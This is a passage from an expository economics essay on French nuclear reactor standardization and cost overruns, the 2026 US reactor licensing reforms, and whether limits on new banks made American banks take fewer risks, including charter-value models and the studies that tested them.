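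Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used a larger sample of 128 French and American observations, counting each French pair once. They found that experience lowered costs only when the same architect-engineer, the firm that supervises a plant's construction, had already built the same model. Experience with other models made projects slower. Their estimated elasticity of 0.124 implies that the second unit of a model costs about 8 percent less than the first, not 12.4 percent less as they concluded.

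In France the architect-engineer was always EDF, so the learning in this study is that of the customer managing the projects. The study gives no separate estimate for the company that made the reactors. Utilities that acted as their own architect-engineers also built for about 23 percent less than those that hired another firm, similar to the American result.

### The same flaw in sixteen reactors

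A standard design can also repeat a mistake across reactors. In late 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, EDF found cracks near welds in the pipes of the safety injection system, which supplies cooling water in an emergency. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain cracks in a corrosive environment. EDF then found similar defects in the other three N4 reactors and in a P'4 reactor at Penly. In *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, Simon (2024), an ASN official, described the first discovery as accidental.

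EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* classed 16 of France's 56 remaining reactors as vulnerable. These were the twelve P'4s and four N4s, which had about 35 percent of the fleet's capacity. According to Nuclear Engineering International, EDF took twelve reactors off the grid for inspection and blamed the pipe layout, which let warm and cool water separate and strain the metal. The other 40 reactors, all of older series, had little or no vulnerability. The flaw was therefore concentrated in the designs furthest from the Westinghouse original.

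French nuclear output fell to 279 terawatt-hours in 2022, down 81.7 terawatt-hours, or 23 percent, from 2021. The share of the fleet's capacity available to run fell from 72.9 to 58.1 percent. Zawya's *France's 2022 electricity production falls to 30-year low* (2023) reports that France became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980. S&P Global (2023) attributed most of the drop in nuclear output to corrosion outages at a dozen reactors. Maintenance that EDF had postponed during the pandemic also contributed.

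Uniformity made the repairs easier. EDF replaced pipes on ten reactors in 2022 and planned to treat the other six in 2023, handling the whole P'4 series as one job. If every plant had been different, a bad layout would have affected fewer of them, but engineers would have had to study each separately. A shutdown still costs much more when a third of a country's nuclear capacity shares a defect, which gives both the utility and the regulator a reason to hesitate.

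### Flamanville 3

By the early 1980s EDF had more reactors on order than France needed. The government cut new orders but kept about two a year, partly to preserve the industry's skills. Spreading the work out probably lengthened construction times. Framatome then went without a new order from 1992 until a Finnish utility bought a reactor in the early 2000s. In December 2007 work began in Normandy on Flamanville 3, which used the EPR, a 1,600-megawatt design that Framatome had developed with the German company Siemens.

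Within a year, Flamanville 3 was a year late and 20 percent over budget. The ASN stopped work for a few weeks in 2008 because of problems with the quality of concrete, welding and steel framing. EDF first estimated the cost at about €3.3 billion. By December 2022 the estimate had reached €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, without interest, and EDF expected to load fuel in early 2024, more than sixteen years after construction began. It had repaired 56 percent of the 122 welds that needed work in the circuit that carries steam to the turbine. At about €8,250 per kilowatt, Flamanville 3 cost more than three times as much as the reactors at Chooz.

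A long gap in orders is a plausible reason for the bad welds and poor planning, but the EPR was also a new and very large design. The two reactors at Chooz had long delays too, taking twelve years to reach their first chain reaction, even though Framatome still had recent experience then.

The United States had a similar experience at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where two new Westinghouse reactors cost about $35 billion. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites a Department of Energy report that blamed faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and an inexperienced workforce after a 30-year break. The United States once had several reactor makers and still lost its skills, so the break in orders is a better explanation than the number of makers. The second Vogtle reactor cost less than the first.

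France has chosen the same partnership for its next reactors, the EPR2, which EDF and Framatome designed. In early 2025 the Cour des comptes said the program's profitability was still unknown and its financing undecided, according to pv magazine's *France's top audit body questions feasibility of EDF's nuclear plans* (2025).

### One maker, one design or state money?

The French program had few vendors, a standard design and state finance from the start, so French data alone cannot separate their effects. Comparing countries helps a little. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured how uniform the reactors under construction were with an index that adds up the squared share of each model. A value of 1 means that every reactor under construction was the same model.

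| Country | Reactors | Average build time (years) | Uniformity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50 | 4.1 | 0.34 |
| South Korea | 23 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| France | 58 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| Canada | 22 | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| United States | 98 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

The country averages show no consistent link between uniformity and speed. Britain had the most uniform program and was nearly as slow as the United States, while Japan was the fastest with less uniformity than France. After the researchers controlled for reactor size, country and other factors, uniformity was associated with shorter build times. Their estimates imply that the French mix of models shortened construction by 9 to 17 percent, given the gap between the French and American indexes. The actual difference was 30 percent, so uniformity could explain between a quarter and a half of it. Much of the rest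 probably came from changing American rules. The researchers also estimated that the Three Mile Island accident lengthened American projects by about 31 percent and had no clear effect on French ones.

The case for a single reactor maker is weaker. Framatome made all 58 French reactors, so there is no French rival to compare it with, and Japan built faster with three domestic makers. A fragmented market can prevent a standard design, as it did in the United States, but a large customer could impose one design on several makers. South Korea's state-owned utility fixed a standard design in 1984, and the reported cost per kilowatt of its reactors fell by about half between the 1970s and the late 1990s. Koomey and colleagues warn that no one has independently audited these figures.

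State finance did the most to keep Framatome in business. Like American utilities, French planners overestimated demand. In 1973 they expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, and it used about 430. EDF reduced its orders but kept building, and its debt reached nearly twice its yearly revenue in the early 1980s. It later exported about a fifth of its nuclear electricity and encouraged households to heat with electricity. A private American utility could not have borrowed on that scale to build plants it did not need. But the Tennessee Valley Authority could borrow easily and still canceled reactors, so Framatome's survival also depended on a government that wanted the program to continue.

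## Are new reactor makers entering as licensing is loosened?

France kept its one reactor maker in business with steady orders from a state-owned utility. The United States has recently tried to attract several new makers by speeding up licensing and having the Army buy reactors. Most of the newcomers build microreactors, which produce about 20 megawatts or less, compared with 1,000 or more for a typical plant ordered in the 1970s. Six private companies started up test reactors between June and August 2026, but a working test reactor still needs much more development before it can be sold as a product.

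### Parts 52 and 53

Under the old two-step license, a utility built most of a plant before it knew whether it would be allowed to operate the plant. Part 52 of the NRC's regulations removes much of that risk. A reactor maker can have the NRC certify a design, which settles the design questions for later plants that use it. A utility can then apply for a combined license to build and operate a plant. Opponents still have a limited chance of a hearing before the plant starts up (National Law Review, 2026).

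The two new reactors at Vogtle took this route and still cost about $35 billion, partly because the engineering was incomplete. A company can settle the safety questions about a design long before it has worked out how to build the reactor.

The NRC wrote its older rules mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a molten-salt or gas-cooled design needed many exemptions. Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026, gives makers of any type of reactor an optional third path beside Parts 50 and 52 (NRC, 2026). The NRC sets the safety results that a plant must achieve, and the applicant uses risk analysis to show that its design achieves them. This flexibility requires more analysis because applicants must develop robust risk models, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

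Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC officials expect Part 53 reviews to take 18 months or less and possibly halve the cost of an application. In the model from the first section, halving the fixed cost from 16 to 8 makes room for three firms instead of two. The real effect would be smaller, because a reactor maker also has to pay for design work, testing and a factory. The forecast also comes from the regulator itself and was made before anyone had used the rule.

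### The rules of 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to speed up licensing. President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale and sets deadlines for its licensing decisions. The NRC's hearing rules are now based on reviews of 18 months for most new reactors and 12 months for many simpler applications.

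The table lists the main rules that the NRC issued after Part 53. It made the April rule under the ADVANCE Act.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Proposed or final | Main change for an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | Mandatory hearings | Final | More flexibility in hearings that the NRC must hold even if nobody objects |
| May 1 | Part 57, for microreactors | Proposed | Rapid licensing of reactors meant for high-volume production |
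| July 1 | Overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed | 17 changes, covering a plant's whole life |
| July 7 | Environmental reviews | Proposed | Narrower reviews, with deadlines and page limits |
| October 22 | Energy and War Department test data | Final | Results from a demonstration reactor can support a commercial application |
| November 3 | Hearing schedules | Final | Most contested hearings end in about a year |
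| November 17 | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Direct final | Outside experts review fewer applications |

The July overhaul is the largest of these, at 553 pages according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. One provision responds to developers who want to start early on the parts of a plant that do not affect safety, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The environmental proposal would limit reviews to effects within the NRC's own authority and let applicants prepare the documents themselves, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). This proposal would cut back the kind of review that the Calvert Cliffs ruling forced on the Atomic Energy Commission in 1971.

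The October rule matters most to newcomers because many of them start with a test reactor outside the NRC's system. The NRC now lets a company cite an earlier authorization by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) as evidence that its design can perform its safety functions. The company has to show how that evidence satisfies the NRC's requirements and account for any changes to the design, the site or the hazards.

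An opponent of a plant can ask a licensing board to hear a contention, which is a specific objection to the application. Hearings used to wait until the NRC's staff had finished its technical review, but under the November 3 rule they start soon after the board admits a contention and run alongside the review. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that the NRC's general counsel expects hearings to end no later than the review. The NRC did not change the standard for admitting contentions, and after public comments it dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing organizations.

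This schedule helps a newcomer less than a company with an approved design, and a company benefits most from its second plant onward. According to National Law Review, the NRC will usually put a new reactor without an approved design on its "standard" track, which is for the most complex cases. Applications that repeat a reactor someone has already built and operated go on a "focused" track. The NRC expects to finish reviews on either track in about 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest cases in under six months.

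### Seven test reactors

In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose 11 projects from 10 companies for a pilot program. The companies pay their own costs and test under the department's authorization instead of an NRC license. Each project must pass five stages: a partnership agreement, a safety design agreement, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis, and a review of the reactor's readiness to start. Another executive order had set a goal of three reactors reaching criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.

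Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists seven new designs that reached this point during the year.

| Critical in 2026 | Maker | Program or place |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Federal research center in Nevada |
| June 4 | Antares Nuclear | Energy Department program |
| June 18 | Valar Atomics | Energy Department program |
| June 30 | Deployable Energy | Energy Department program |
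| July 4 | Aalo Atomics | Energy Department program |
| August 5 | Oklo | Energy Department program |
| August 24 | Westinghouse (one-fifth scale) | Federal research center in Nevada |

Antares started its reactor less than ten months after the department chose it. By November two more companies, Radiant and Last Energy, had won approval for their final safety analyses and needed only to pass the readiness review before loading fuel or starting up.

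These were tests of the physics, and none of the seven reactors ran at sustained power. Antares has taken its reactor apart to make room for another, which it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027. The newcomers are behind where the light-water makers were in 1962, when small plants worked but could not compete with coal.

The NRC's new rules can't have caused these start-ups. All seven came before October 22, when the NRC finalized the first major change to its reactor rules under Executive Order 14300, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The private companies in the pilot program had a different regulator, which had a deadline to meet.

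### License, fuel or finance?

A company that wants to sell reactors to utilities or data centers still needs NRC approval. Radiant, which makes a 1-megawatt reactor called Kaleidos, has applied for a license to receive and prepare fuel at a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The NRC accepted the application for review on May 1, 2026, and had not granted the license by November 23, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Later steps at the site, such as fueling and testing reactors before delivery, would need separate licenses. These fixed costs are high for a reactor that produces about a thousandth as much electricity as a large one. Part 57 would make it easier to license many copies, but it is only a proposal.

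Fuel is a slower problem to solve. American plants supply only 20 to 30 percent of the enrichment the country's reactors need. Many new designs also need high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is more concentrated than ordinary reactor fuel and even harder to buy. On December 1, 2026, the NRC licensed a laser enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, that could more than double domestic output. Global Laser Enrichment had applied in August 2025, so the review took less than 16 months. Sinha (2026), in *World-First*, reports that the company plans to begin production by the end of 2030. On that schedule, the review will take up about a quarter of the time between application and production. The House and Senate have each passed a bill that would let companies start building enrichment plants before getting a license, but neither had become law by mid-November.

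Finance is hardest to find for the first few units of a design, because they cost more and buyers would rather wait for cheaper later units. The Department of Energy estimates that a design may need up to ten deployments to reach commercial maturity, according to the newsletter genathekernel (2026). If costs fell with repetition at the rate Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found for French and American plants, the tenth unit would cost about 25 percent less than the first.

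The ARC Act, a Senate bill, would have taxpayers share the risk of cost overruns. The borrower would cover all costs up to 120 percent of an approved estimate. Beyond that, the government would pay half of each extra dollar, up to 30 percent of the estimate or $1.2 billion, whichever is less. If a $2 billion reactor cost $3.2 billion, the borrower would pay the first $400 million of the overrun and half of the remaining $800 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million. If a reactor cost four times its first estimate, as Flamanville 3 did, the government's payment would reach the cap and cover about a tenth of the overrun. In November 2026 the bill had one cosponsor and had not had a hearing.

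Paying for the first units is probably a bigger barrier now than the license. Companies can get permission to run a test reactor within a year, and the NRC reviewed a new kind of enrichment plant in 16 months, but neither gives a reactor maker a customer. A quicker license should also make financing cheaper, though, because investors charge more for a project that a regulator might delay.

### The Army as first customer

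On August 26, 2026, the Army chose five companies to put microreactors on its bases under its Janus program. They are Antares, Radiant, BWXT, and two companies that were already selling reactors in the 1960s, General Atomics and Westinghouse.

The U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026) reports microreactor awards of up to $2.2 billion over fiscal years 2027 to 2031. The companies will own and run the reactors, and the Army will pay them only when they reach technical milestones. Jeff Waksman, a senior Army official for energy, expects private investors to supply most of the money, according to Federal News Network's *Army awards $2.2B in contracts for nuclear microreactors* (2026). The investors will therefore still carry much of the risk, but the companies now have a buyer.

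The Army also controls the number of vendors. According to MeriTalk's *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites for Janus Program*, it can cancel a weak company's later milestones without a termination fee and give the money to another vendor or a new one. Waksman said he wanted competition at all times and saw a "very real chance" of one or more companies failing. EDF also began with competing suppliers, but it settled on one type of reactor within a few years.

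Five designs may be too many for each to get cheaper. The Army expects more than 20 reactors in all, or about four per vendor, which is close to the 1981 American average for each pairing of vendor and engineering firm. Radiant plans to deploy 15 reactors for the Army by 2030. If it does, the other four vendors may build only one or two each.

Waksman said that nobody knows what microreactors will cost. Radiant's agreement is worth up to $750 million. If all of that went to 15 reactors of 1 megawatt each, they would cost $50,000 per kilowatt before counting any private money, several times Flamanville 3's cost per kilowatt. The contracts also cover the first year of operation, and early units carry development costs. The Army can justify a high price because it wants power that keeps running when the grid fails. Most other customers need that less, so a reactor that suits the Army may be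 too expensive for a utility.

### Staff losses and independent review

The NRC is promising faster reviews while it loses experienced reviewers. The White House budget for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior people and that interns and fellows would replace them. A staff shortage makes mistakes more likely. It could also defeat the purpose of the reforms by slowing reviews, as it did at the Atomic Energy Commission in the late 1960s. The NRC expects the October rule to increase its capacity, because reviewers can start from existing evidence.

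The NRC is also narrowing the work of its outside experts. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will review only what the law requires and will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will lose its routine role in license renewals and its power to recommend new rules and get a reply within 90 days. The NRC made the change through a direct final rule, which agencies use when they expect no serious objections. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the expected savings at less than $400,000 a year, which is a weak reason for the change. The NRC's chairman made a better argument, that the experts' time should go to new and safety-significant questions. Newcomers' designs should still get the committee's attention,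 since many are novel.

Critics of the October rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Oregon Department of Energy, worry more about independence. Opponents argued in public comments that the rule could bypass civilian oversight because some of the other departments' data may be secret. They added that those departments may accept different levels of risk and have different rules for containing an accident. The Department of Energy and the Army now both promote and regulate reactors, as the Atomic Energy Commission did until Congress broke it up. The Army wants a reactor running by the end of September 2028 and will license that reactor itself.

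The NRC replied that it will still review every application independently and that the rule hands none of its functions to another agency. It also added a subsection clarifying that applicants must meet all existing requirements. This answers the legal objection, but Executive Order 14300 also says that NRC reviewers should not revisit risks that the other departments have already addressed. If reviewers follow that instruction closely, their review will be only as good as the earlier one. The public may learn more about those earlier reviews. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that on November 11 the House passed a bill to make the Department of Energy disclose more about the nuclear facilities it authorizes.

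## Did limits on new banks make banks take fewer risks?

There are too few reactor makers, and too few serious accidents, to show whether protection from newcomers makes a licensed company more careful. American banking is a better test because the country had thousands of banks, governments loosened the limits on them at different times, and many failed. For almost fifty years after 1933, the law protected banks from competition and very few failed. In the 1980s, with much of that protection gone, failures rose sharply. One explanation is that the protected banks had more to lose, so they took fewer risks.

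### The limits after the banking collapse

About 40 percent of American banks failed in the four years after the 1929 stock market crash. Klausner (1991), in *An Economic Analysis of Bank Regulatory Reform*, describes the system that followed as an exchange in which banks got some monopoly power in their local markets but had to stay out of most other businesses. Securities firms could no longer take deposits.

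Before 1935 the states and the federal government competed to charter banks, so an applicant could try one if the other refused. The Banking Act of 1935 weakened this competition by applying the "convenience and needs" test, a loose test for limiting the number of banks, to banks that wanted federal deposit insurance. To get insurance, a new state bank now had to win the FDIC's approval or join the Federal Reserve System. Three federal agencies could turn banks away, which left applicants a little room to choose among them.

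Federal law also held national banks to their home states' limits on branching. Lawmakers kept these limits even though many single-office banks had failed in the early 1930s. In the mid-1970s, only 14 states allowed in-state branching, according to the Cato Institute (2019). The Douglas Amendment of 1956 also barred bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from buying a bank in another state unless that state allowed it, and no state did until 1978.

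The third limit was on interest paid to depositors. Banks could pay none on checking accounts, and the Federal Reserve capped the rates on savings accounts. These ceilings would not have protected profits for long without limits on entry. If banks lend at 6 percent and can pay savers no more than 3, new banks will keep opening and spending money on offices and free services until the extra profit is gone.

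### How far bank formation fell

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate in 1965. He compared the years before the Banking Act of 1935 with the period from 1936 to 1962, and concluded that the new rules had cut bank formation by at least half. In the raw figures, new banks each year averaged about 1.7 percent of those already in business between 1921 and 1935, excluding 1933 and 1934, when many closed banks reopened. From 1936 to 1962 the average was 0.7 percent, almost 60 percent lower. Stigler's figure of 60 percent is also based on Peltzman's research.

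Peltzman probably overstated the effect. He used bank profits to predict how many banks would have opened without the rules, and higher profits led him to expect more openings. But limits on entry themselves raise profits, so his method exaggerated the shortfall. Linda and Franklin Edwards reworked his data in 1974 to address this and still found that the rules had cut entry substantially. The raw comparison has a different weakness, because the later period includes the end of the Depression and the Second World War, when few people would have opened a bank under any rules.

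Regulators loosened the limits on new banks well before the bank failures of the 1980s. James Saxon, who became Comptroller of the Currency in November 1961, granted charters more freely than his predecessors. The entry of new banks had slowed again by 1966 but picked up from 1968, and from 1962 to 1983 it averaged about the same as before 1935. The number of bank and savings offices almost tripled between the early 1950s and the early 1980s. Any protection from competition that banks still had in the late 1970s therefore came mostly from limits on branching and ceilings on deposit rates.

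### Why a profitable bank might be careful

A bank that fails forfeits its charter value, the profits it would have made later. Suppose a prudent bank earns m every year. The discount factor δ is what a dollar next year is worth today, so if δ is 0.9, next year's dollar is worth 90 cents. The bank's profits, including this year's, are then worth

V = m + δm + δ²m + … = m/(1 − δ)

Now suppose that the bank could spend a year making riskier loans, which would add an amount g to its expected profit. The gamble succeeds with probability θ. If it fails, the regulator closes the bank, and the bank loses everything from next year on, which is worth δV today. The bank stays prudent if the gain is smaller than the expected loss:

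g < δ(1 − θ)V

If δ = 0.9 and θ = 0.8, a bank that earns 1 a year is worth 10, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. A bank that earns 0.5 a year is worth 5, so its expected loss is 0.9. A gamble worth 1.2 would tempt the second bank but not the first.

The answer is the same if the banks gamble every year. The second bank would earn 1.7 a year until a gamble failed, which would take five years on average. Its profits would be worth about 6.1, more than the 5 it gets from prudence. The first bank's profits would be worth about 7.9 if it gambled, compared with 10 if it did not.

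Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, derive this condition from a model in which banks compete for deposits. A gamble can be profitable for the bank even when it wastes money overall, because deposit insurance shifts losses to the insurer. For example, a bank takes $100 in insured deposits at 4 percent. Safe loans pay 5 percent, which leaves the bank $1. Risky loans pay 6.75 percent with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise lose a fifth of the money, so their average return is only 1.4 percent. But the bank keeps $2.75 when they succeed and pays nothing when they fail, so its expected profit is $2.20, while the insurer's expected cost is $4.80.

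The condition also depends on interest rates. If rates rise and δ falls to 0.85, the first bank's expected loss drops from 1.8 to about 1.13, and a gamble worth 1.2 now tempts it too, though its yearly profit has not changed. *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Suarez, 1994) presents a model in which banks jump from very safe to very risky behavior when conditions cross a threshold. Small changes in competition, interest rates and regulation could therefore add up for years without visible trouble and then produce a wave of failures. In the same model, a charter is worth nothing under perfect competition because it brings no profit, so closing failed banks does not discourage risk.

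### How the protection wore away

The deposit-rate ceilings failed first. In the 1970s, inflation pushed market interest rates above what banks could legally pay. Money market mutual funds, which buy short-term government and company debt, passed market rates on to savers, and the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch offered an account that worked much like a checking account. Neither needed a bank charter, so both operated outside the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a license and substitutes that do not.

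Computers and better telecommunications made these products possible. Klausner argues that the law, which had protected banks, now hurt them. Securities firms, mutual funds and even industrial companies could take the banks' customers, while the law prevented banks from offering the new products themselves. Banks then competed harder with one another for a shrinking market. On this account, competition from companies that regulators had never licensed removed much of the banks' protection, even though the entry rules had not changed.

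Once savers had alternatives, the ceilings hurt banks more than they helped, and the industry stopped defending them. At congressional hearings in 1979, supporters of repeal cited studies of banking in the 1920s that found no link between the rates banks paid and the risks they took, although later research challenged those studies. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 phased out most of the ceilings. By 1983 all American banks and savings institutions could compete freely on rates, according to *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking* (Matutes and Vives, 2000).

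The geographic limits lasted longer. In 1978 Maine became the first state to admit out-of-state bank holding companies, but only from states that let Maine's companies in. According to an earlier Cato Institute article, no other state let them in at the time, so the law changed nothing at first. By 1990 all but five states allowed in-state branching, and all but five allowed out-of-state companies to own banks. The Riegle–Neal Act of 1994 opened the way to branching across state lines from 1997.

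Letting banks expand across state lines led to a few very large banks. The ten largest bank holding companies' share of the industry's assets rose from 35 percent in 1992 to 61 percent in 2004 (Furlong and Kwan 2005, *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*). Customers still had more places to bank, because the number of commercial bank offices rose from 57,227 in 1984 to 90,117 in 2008 even as the number of banks fell.

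### Did banks with less to lose take more risks?

Bank failures rose from a few a year in the 1970s to roughly 130 a year between 1982 and 1991. Many people blamed deposit insurance, which lets a bank borrow cheaply however risky its loans are, though it had existed since the 1930s without causing much trouble.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that competition had reduced the value of bank charters and so removed insured banks' reason to be careful. The 1988 working paper of the same title gives the sample as 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured charter value by the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their value in its accounts. A high ratio suggests that investors expect profits beyond what the existing loans would earn. The average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered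 by the mid-1980s. Companies with higher ratios held more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. They also paid lower rates on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

This evidence fits the theory, but the ratio is an imperfect measure of charter value. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, points out that a bank's market price also includes the value of its government guarantee, which is worth most to a risky bank. A high ratio can therefore mean either that a bank has a valuable charter or that it is good at passing losses to the insurer. Bad loans, a common measure of risk, also lower a bank's market price, so the ratio and measured risk may be correlated even if charter value has no effect on behavior. Gan also notes that some later studies got different results in different periods, and that one found the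 choices of well-capitalized banks inconsistent with the theory.

To get around these problems, Gan studied savings and loan associations in Texas, which mostly made home loans. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a federal tax law that year made real estate less attractive to investors. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level. The crash wiped out the associations' current profits, so they had only their future business left to lose. If the theory is right, those with good prospects should have become more careful and those with poor prospects should have gambled.

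Gan found that savings associations in more concentrated local markets had higher charter values, and that after the crash, associations with low charter values were more likely to increase their risk. The link between charter value and risk was also stronger after the crash than before it. Comparing the two periods is more reliable than looking at only one, because errors in measuring charter value should affect both in much the same way.

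The Texas evidence is the best support for the theory among the American studies of the 1980s. But the number of competitors in a Texas town depended almost entirely on population density, so Gan did not observe what happens when a regulator restricts entry. Texas law also gave savings associations some of the widest freedom in the country to choose their investments. The results may show how badly hurt lenders behave when they have that freedom, more than how ordinary banks behave.

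Hellmann and colleagues cite an estimate that the national savings and loan crisis cost about $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of a year's national income. Competition for deposits was only part of the cause. Savings associations had lent for decades at fixed rates, and when interest rates rose they had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned. Many became insolvent, and regulators let them stay open. An insolvent lender has little left to lose, so it may take a large gamble to recover. The condition g < δ(1 − θ)V assumes the regulator closes a failed bank at once. If the regulator waits, the threat of losing the charter deters risk-taking much less, however valuable the charter once was.

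### Capital rules or deposit-rate ceilings?

Governments can make banks careful without limiting their number. The main method today is a capital requirement, which forces shareholders to put up some of the money that a bank lends. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that this requirement could replace the protection that banks had lost, but at a higher cost than necessary.

The example above shows why. The table shows a bank's choice for each $100 of deposits, with the same safe and risky loans, δ = 0.9, and shareholders who could earn 10 percent elsewhere. The expected loss is the discounted value of the future profits the bank would lose if the gamble failed, multiplied by the chance that it fails.

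| Situation | Rate paid to depositors | Shareholders' capital | Yearly profit if prudent | Gain from gambling | Expected loss of future profits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little competition | 4.0% | $0 | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.80 | Prudent |
| Strong competition | 4.5% | $0 | $0.50 | $1.30 | $0.90 | Gamble |
| Strong competition with a capital rule | 4.5% | $4 | $0.30 | $0.52 | $0.54 | Prudent |
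| Strong competition with a rate ceiling | 4.2% | $0 | $0.80 | $1.24 | $1.44 | Prudent |

Competition raises the rate that banks pay depositors, which cuts their profit. The higher rate also makes gambling slightly more attractive, because the insurer owes depositors more if the bank fails. The capital rule reduces the gain from gambling by making shareholders bear part of the loss. But capital is expensive, so the rule also reduces yearly profit and makes the charter less valuable. If bankers care enough about the future, the fall in the charter's value can outweigh the reduced gain from gambling, and extra capital then makes them more willing to gamble. In the example, this happens when δ is above about 0.95.

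The capital rule has to be stricter than the table suggests because each bank can change its deposit rate. A bank that plans to gamble expects to earn more on an extra deposit than a prudent bank does, so it can offer savers slightly more than its rivals to win their deposits, then gamble with the money. A ceiling on deposit rates prevents this. Hellmann and colleagues proved that if a country relies on a capital rule alone, some combination of a ceiling and a smaller capital requirement would leave depositors just as well off and banks better off.

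Limiting the number of banks curbs risk-taking less well than a ceiling on deposit rates does, since the remaining banks can still outbid one another for deposits. But it does raise each bank's charter value. Hellmann and colleagues also considered a market that new banks can enter whenever the profits cover their start-up costs. If those costs are low, newcomers will compete away the profits that make banks careful. The government could prevent this by charging a license fee that makes entering cost as much as the charter is worth.

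The main objection to ceilings on deposit interest is practical. In the 1960s and 1970s, banks that could not compete by paying more interest gave away toasters and opened extra branches, which cost money and served customers less well than interest would have. Savers can also move their money to mutual funds, as they did then. Hellmann and colleagues acknowledged both problems and thought ceilings made more sense in countries where many people have no bank nearby. In a rich country, a ceiling would probably work only if it also covered money market funds, which would mean extending bank regulation to companies that are not banks.

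Another option is to charge banks for the risks they take. In a model of deposit competition, Matutes and Vives found that risk-based insurance premiums lead to lower deposit rates and fewer failures than a market without insurance. These premiums do not require scarce charters, but the insurer has to be able to measure the risk. In 1991, Congress let the FDIC charge riskier banks more and required it to intervene earlier as a bank's capital ran down.

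### Could protection make banks riskier?

The charter value argument assumes that banks decide how risky their loans are. In 2005 the economists John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló objected that borrowers' choices also affect the risk. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and a borrower who owes more interest has less to gain from a safe project and more reason to take a risky one. Limiting the number of banks can therefore lead to more defaults and, if the effect is strong enough, make banks less safe even when bankers are cautious.

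David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo replied in 2010 that high loan rates also give a bank more income to cover its losses. For example, a bank might have no capital, pay depositors 2 percent, and lose the interest and half the principal on every loan that defaults. If it charges 8 percent on its loans, it can survive a year in which about 10 percent of them default. If it charges 5 percent, it can survive only about 5.5 percent defaulting. Cheaper loans make this bank safer only if they also cut defaults in a bad year by nearly half. Boyd and De Nicoló had left out this effect by assuming that all of a bank's loans succeed or fail together.

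With both effects in the model, Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the risk of bank failure usually follows a U shape as the number of banks grows. The first few competitors make banks safer, because borrowers' defaults fall quickly when a monopolist has to lower its rates. Further competitors make banks riskier, because their cushion against losses gets too thin. On this view, whether adding banks makes them safer depends on how many a market already has, and the theory doesn't specify where the turning point is.

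Evidence from branching reform also goes against the simple version of the charter value argument. If protection had been keeping banks careful, loan losses should have risen when it ended. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan, as cited by Furlong and Kwan, found that banks' operating costs and loan losses both fell after states permitted statewide branching. Both fell less after states admitted out-of-state owners. Efficient banks grew at the expense of inefficient ones, borrowers got lower loan rates, and state economies grew faster.

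But besides adding competitors, branching reform let banks spread their loans over a larger area, which reduces risk however many rivals they have. Furlong and Kwan add that lower loan rates don't prove that banks lost market power, because even a bank with market power cuts its prices when its costs fall. The reform therefore shows that limiting where a bank can operate was a bad way to make it safe, but it is weaker evidence about limiting the number of banks.

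Furlong and Kwan re-examined charter value using data from 1986 to 2003. Charter value clearly restrained risk in the earlier years, when the average bank's charter was worth little. The average charter later became much more valuable, but its effect on risk weakened. They suggest that fear of losing the charter mattered less because banks held much more capital by then, and lenders and regulators punished risk more directly. They also found that large and efficient banks had the most valuable charters. A bank's charter can therefore be valuable because the bank is good at its business, even if the law does not keep its rivals out.

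A bank's size can also weaken the effect. The 1991 law allowed regulators to rescue a failing bank's creditors if the failure would seriously harm the economy, so investors may conclude that the largest banks will always get help. Those banks then have less reason to fear losing their valuable charters, and a policy that leaves a country with a few giant banks could create the same problem.

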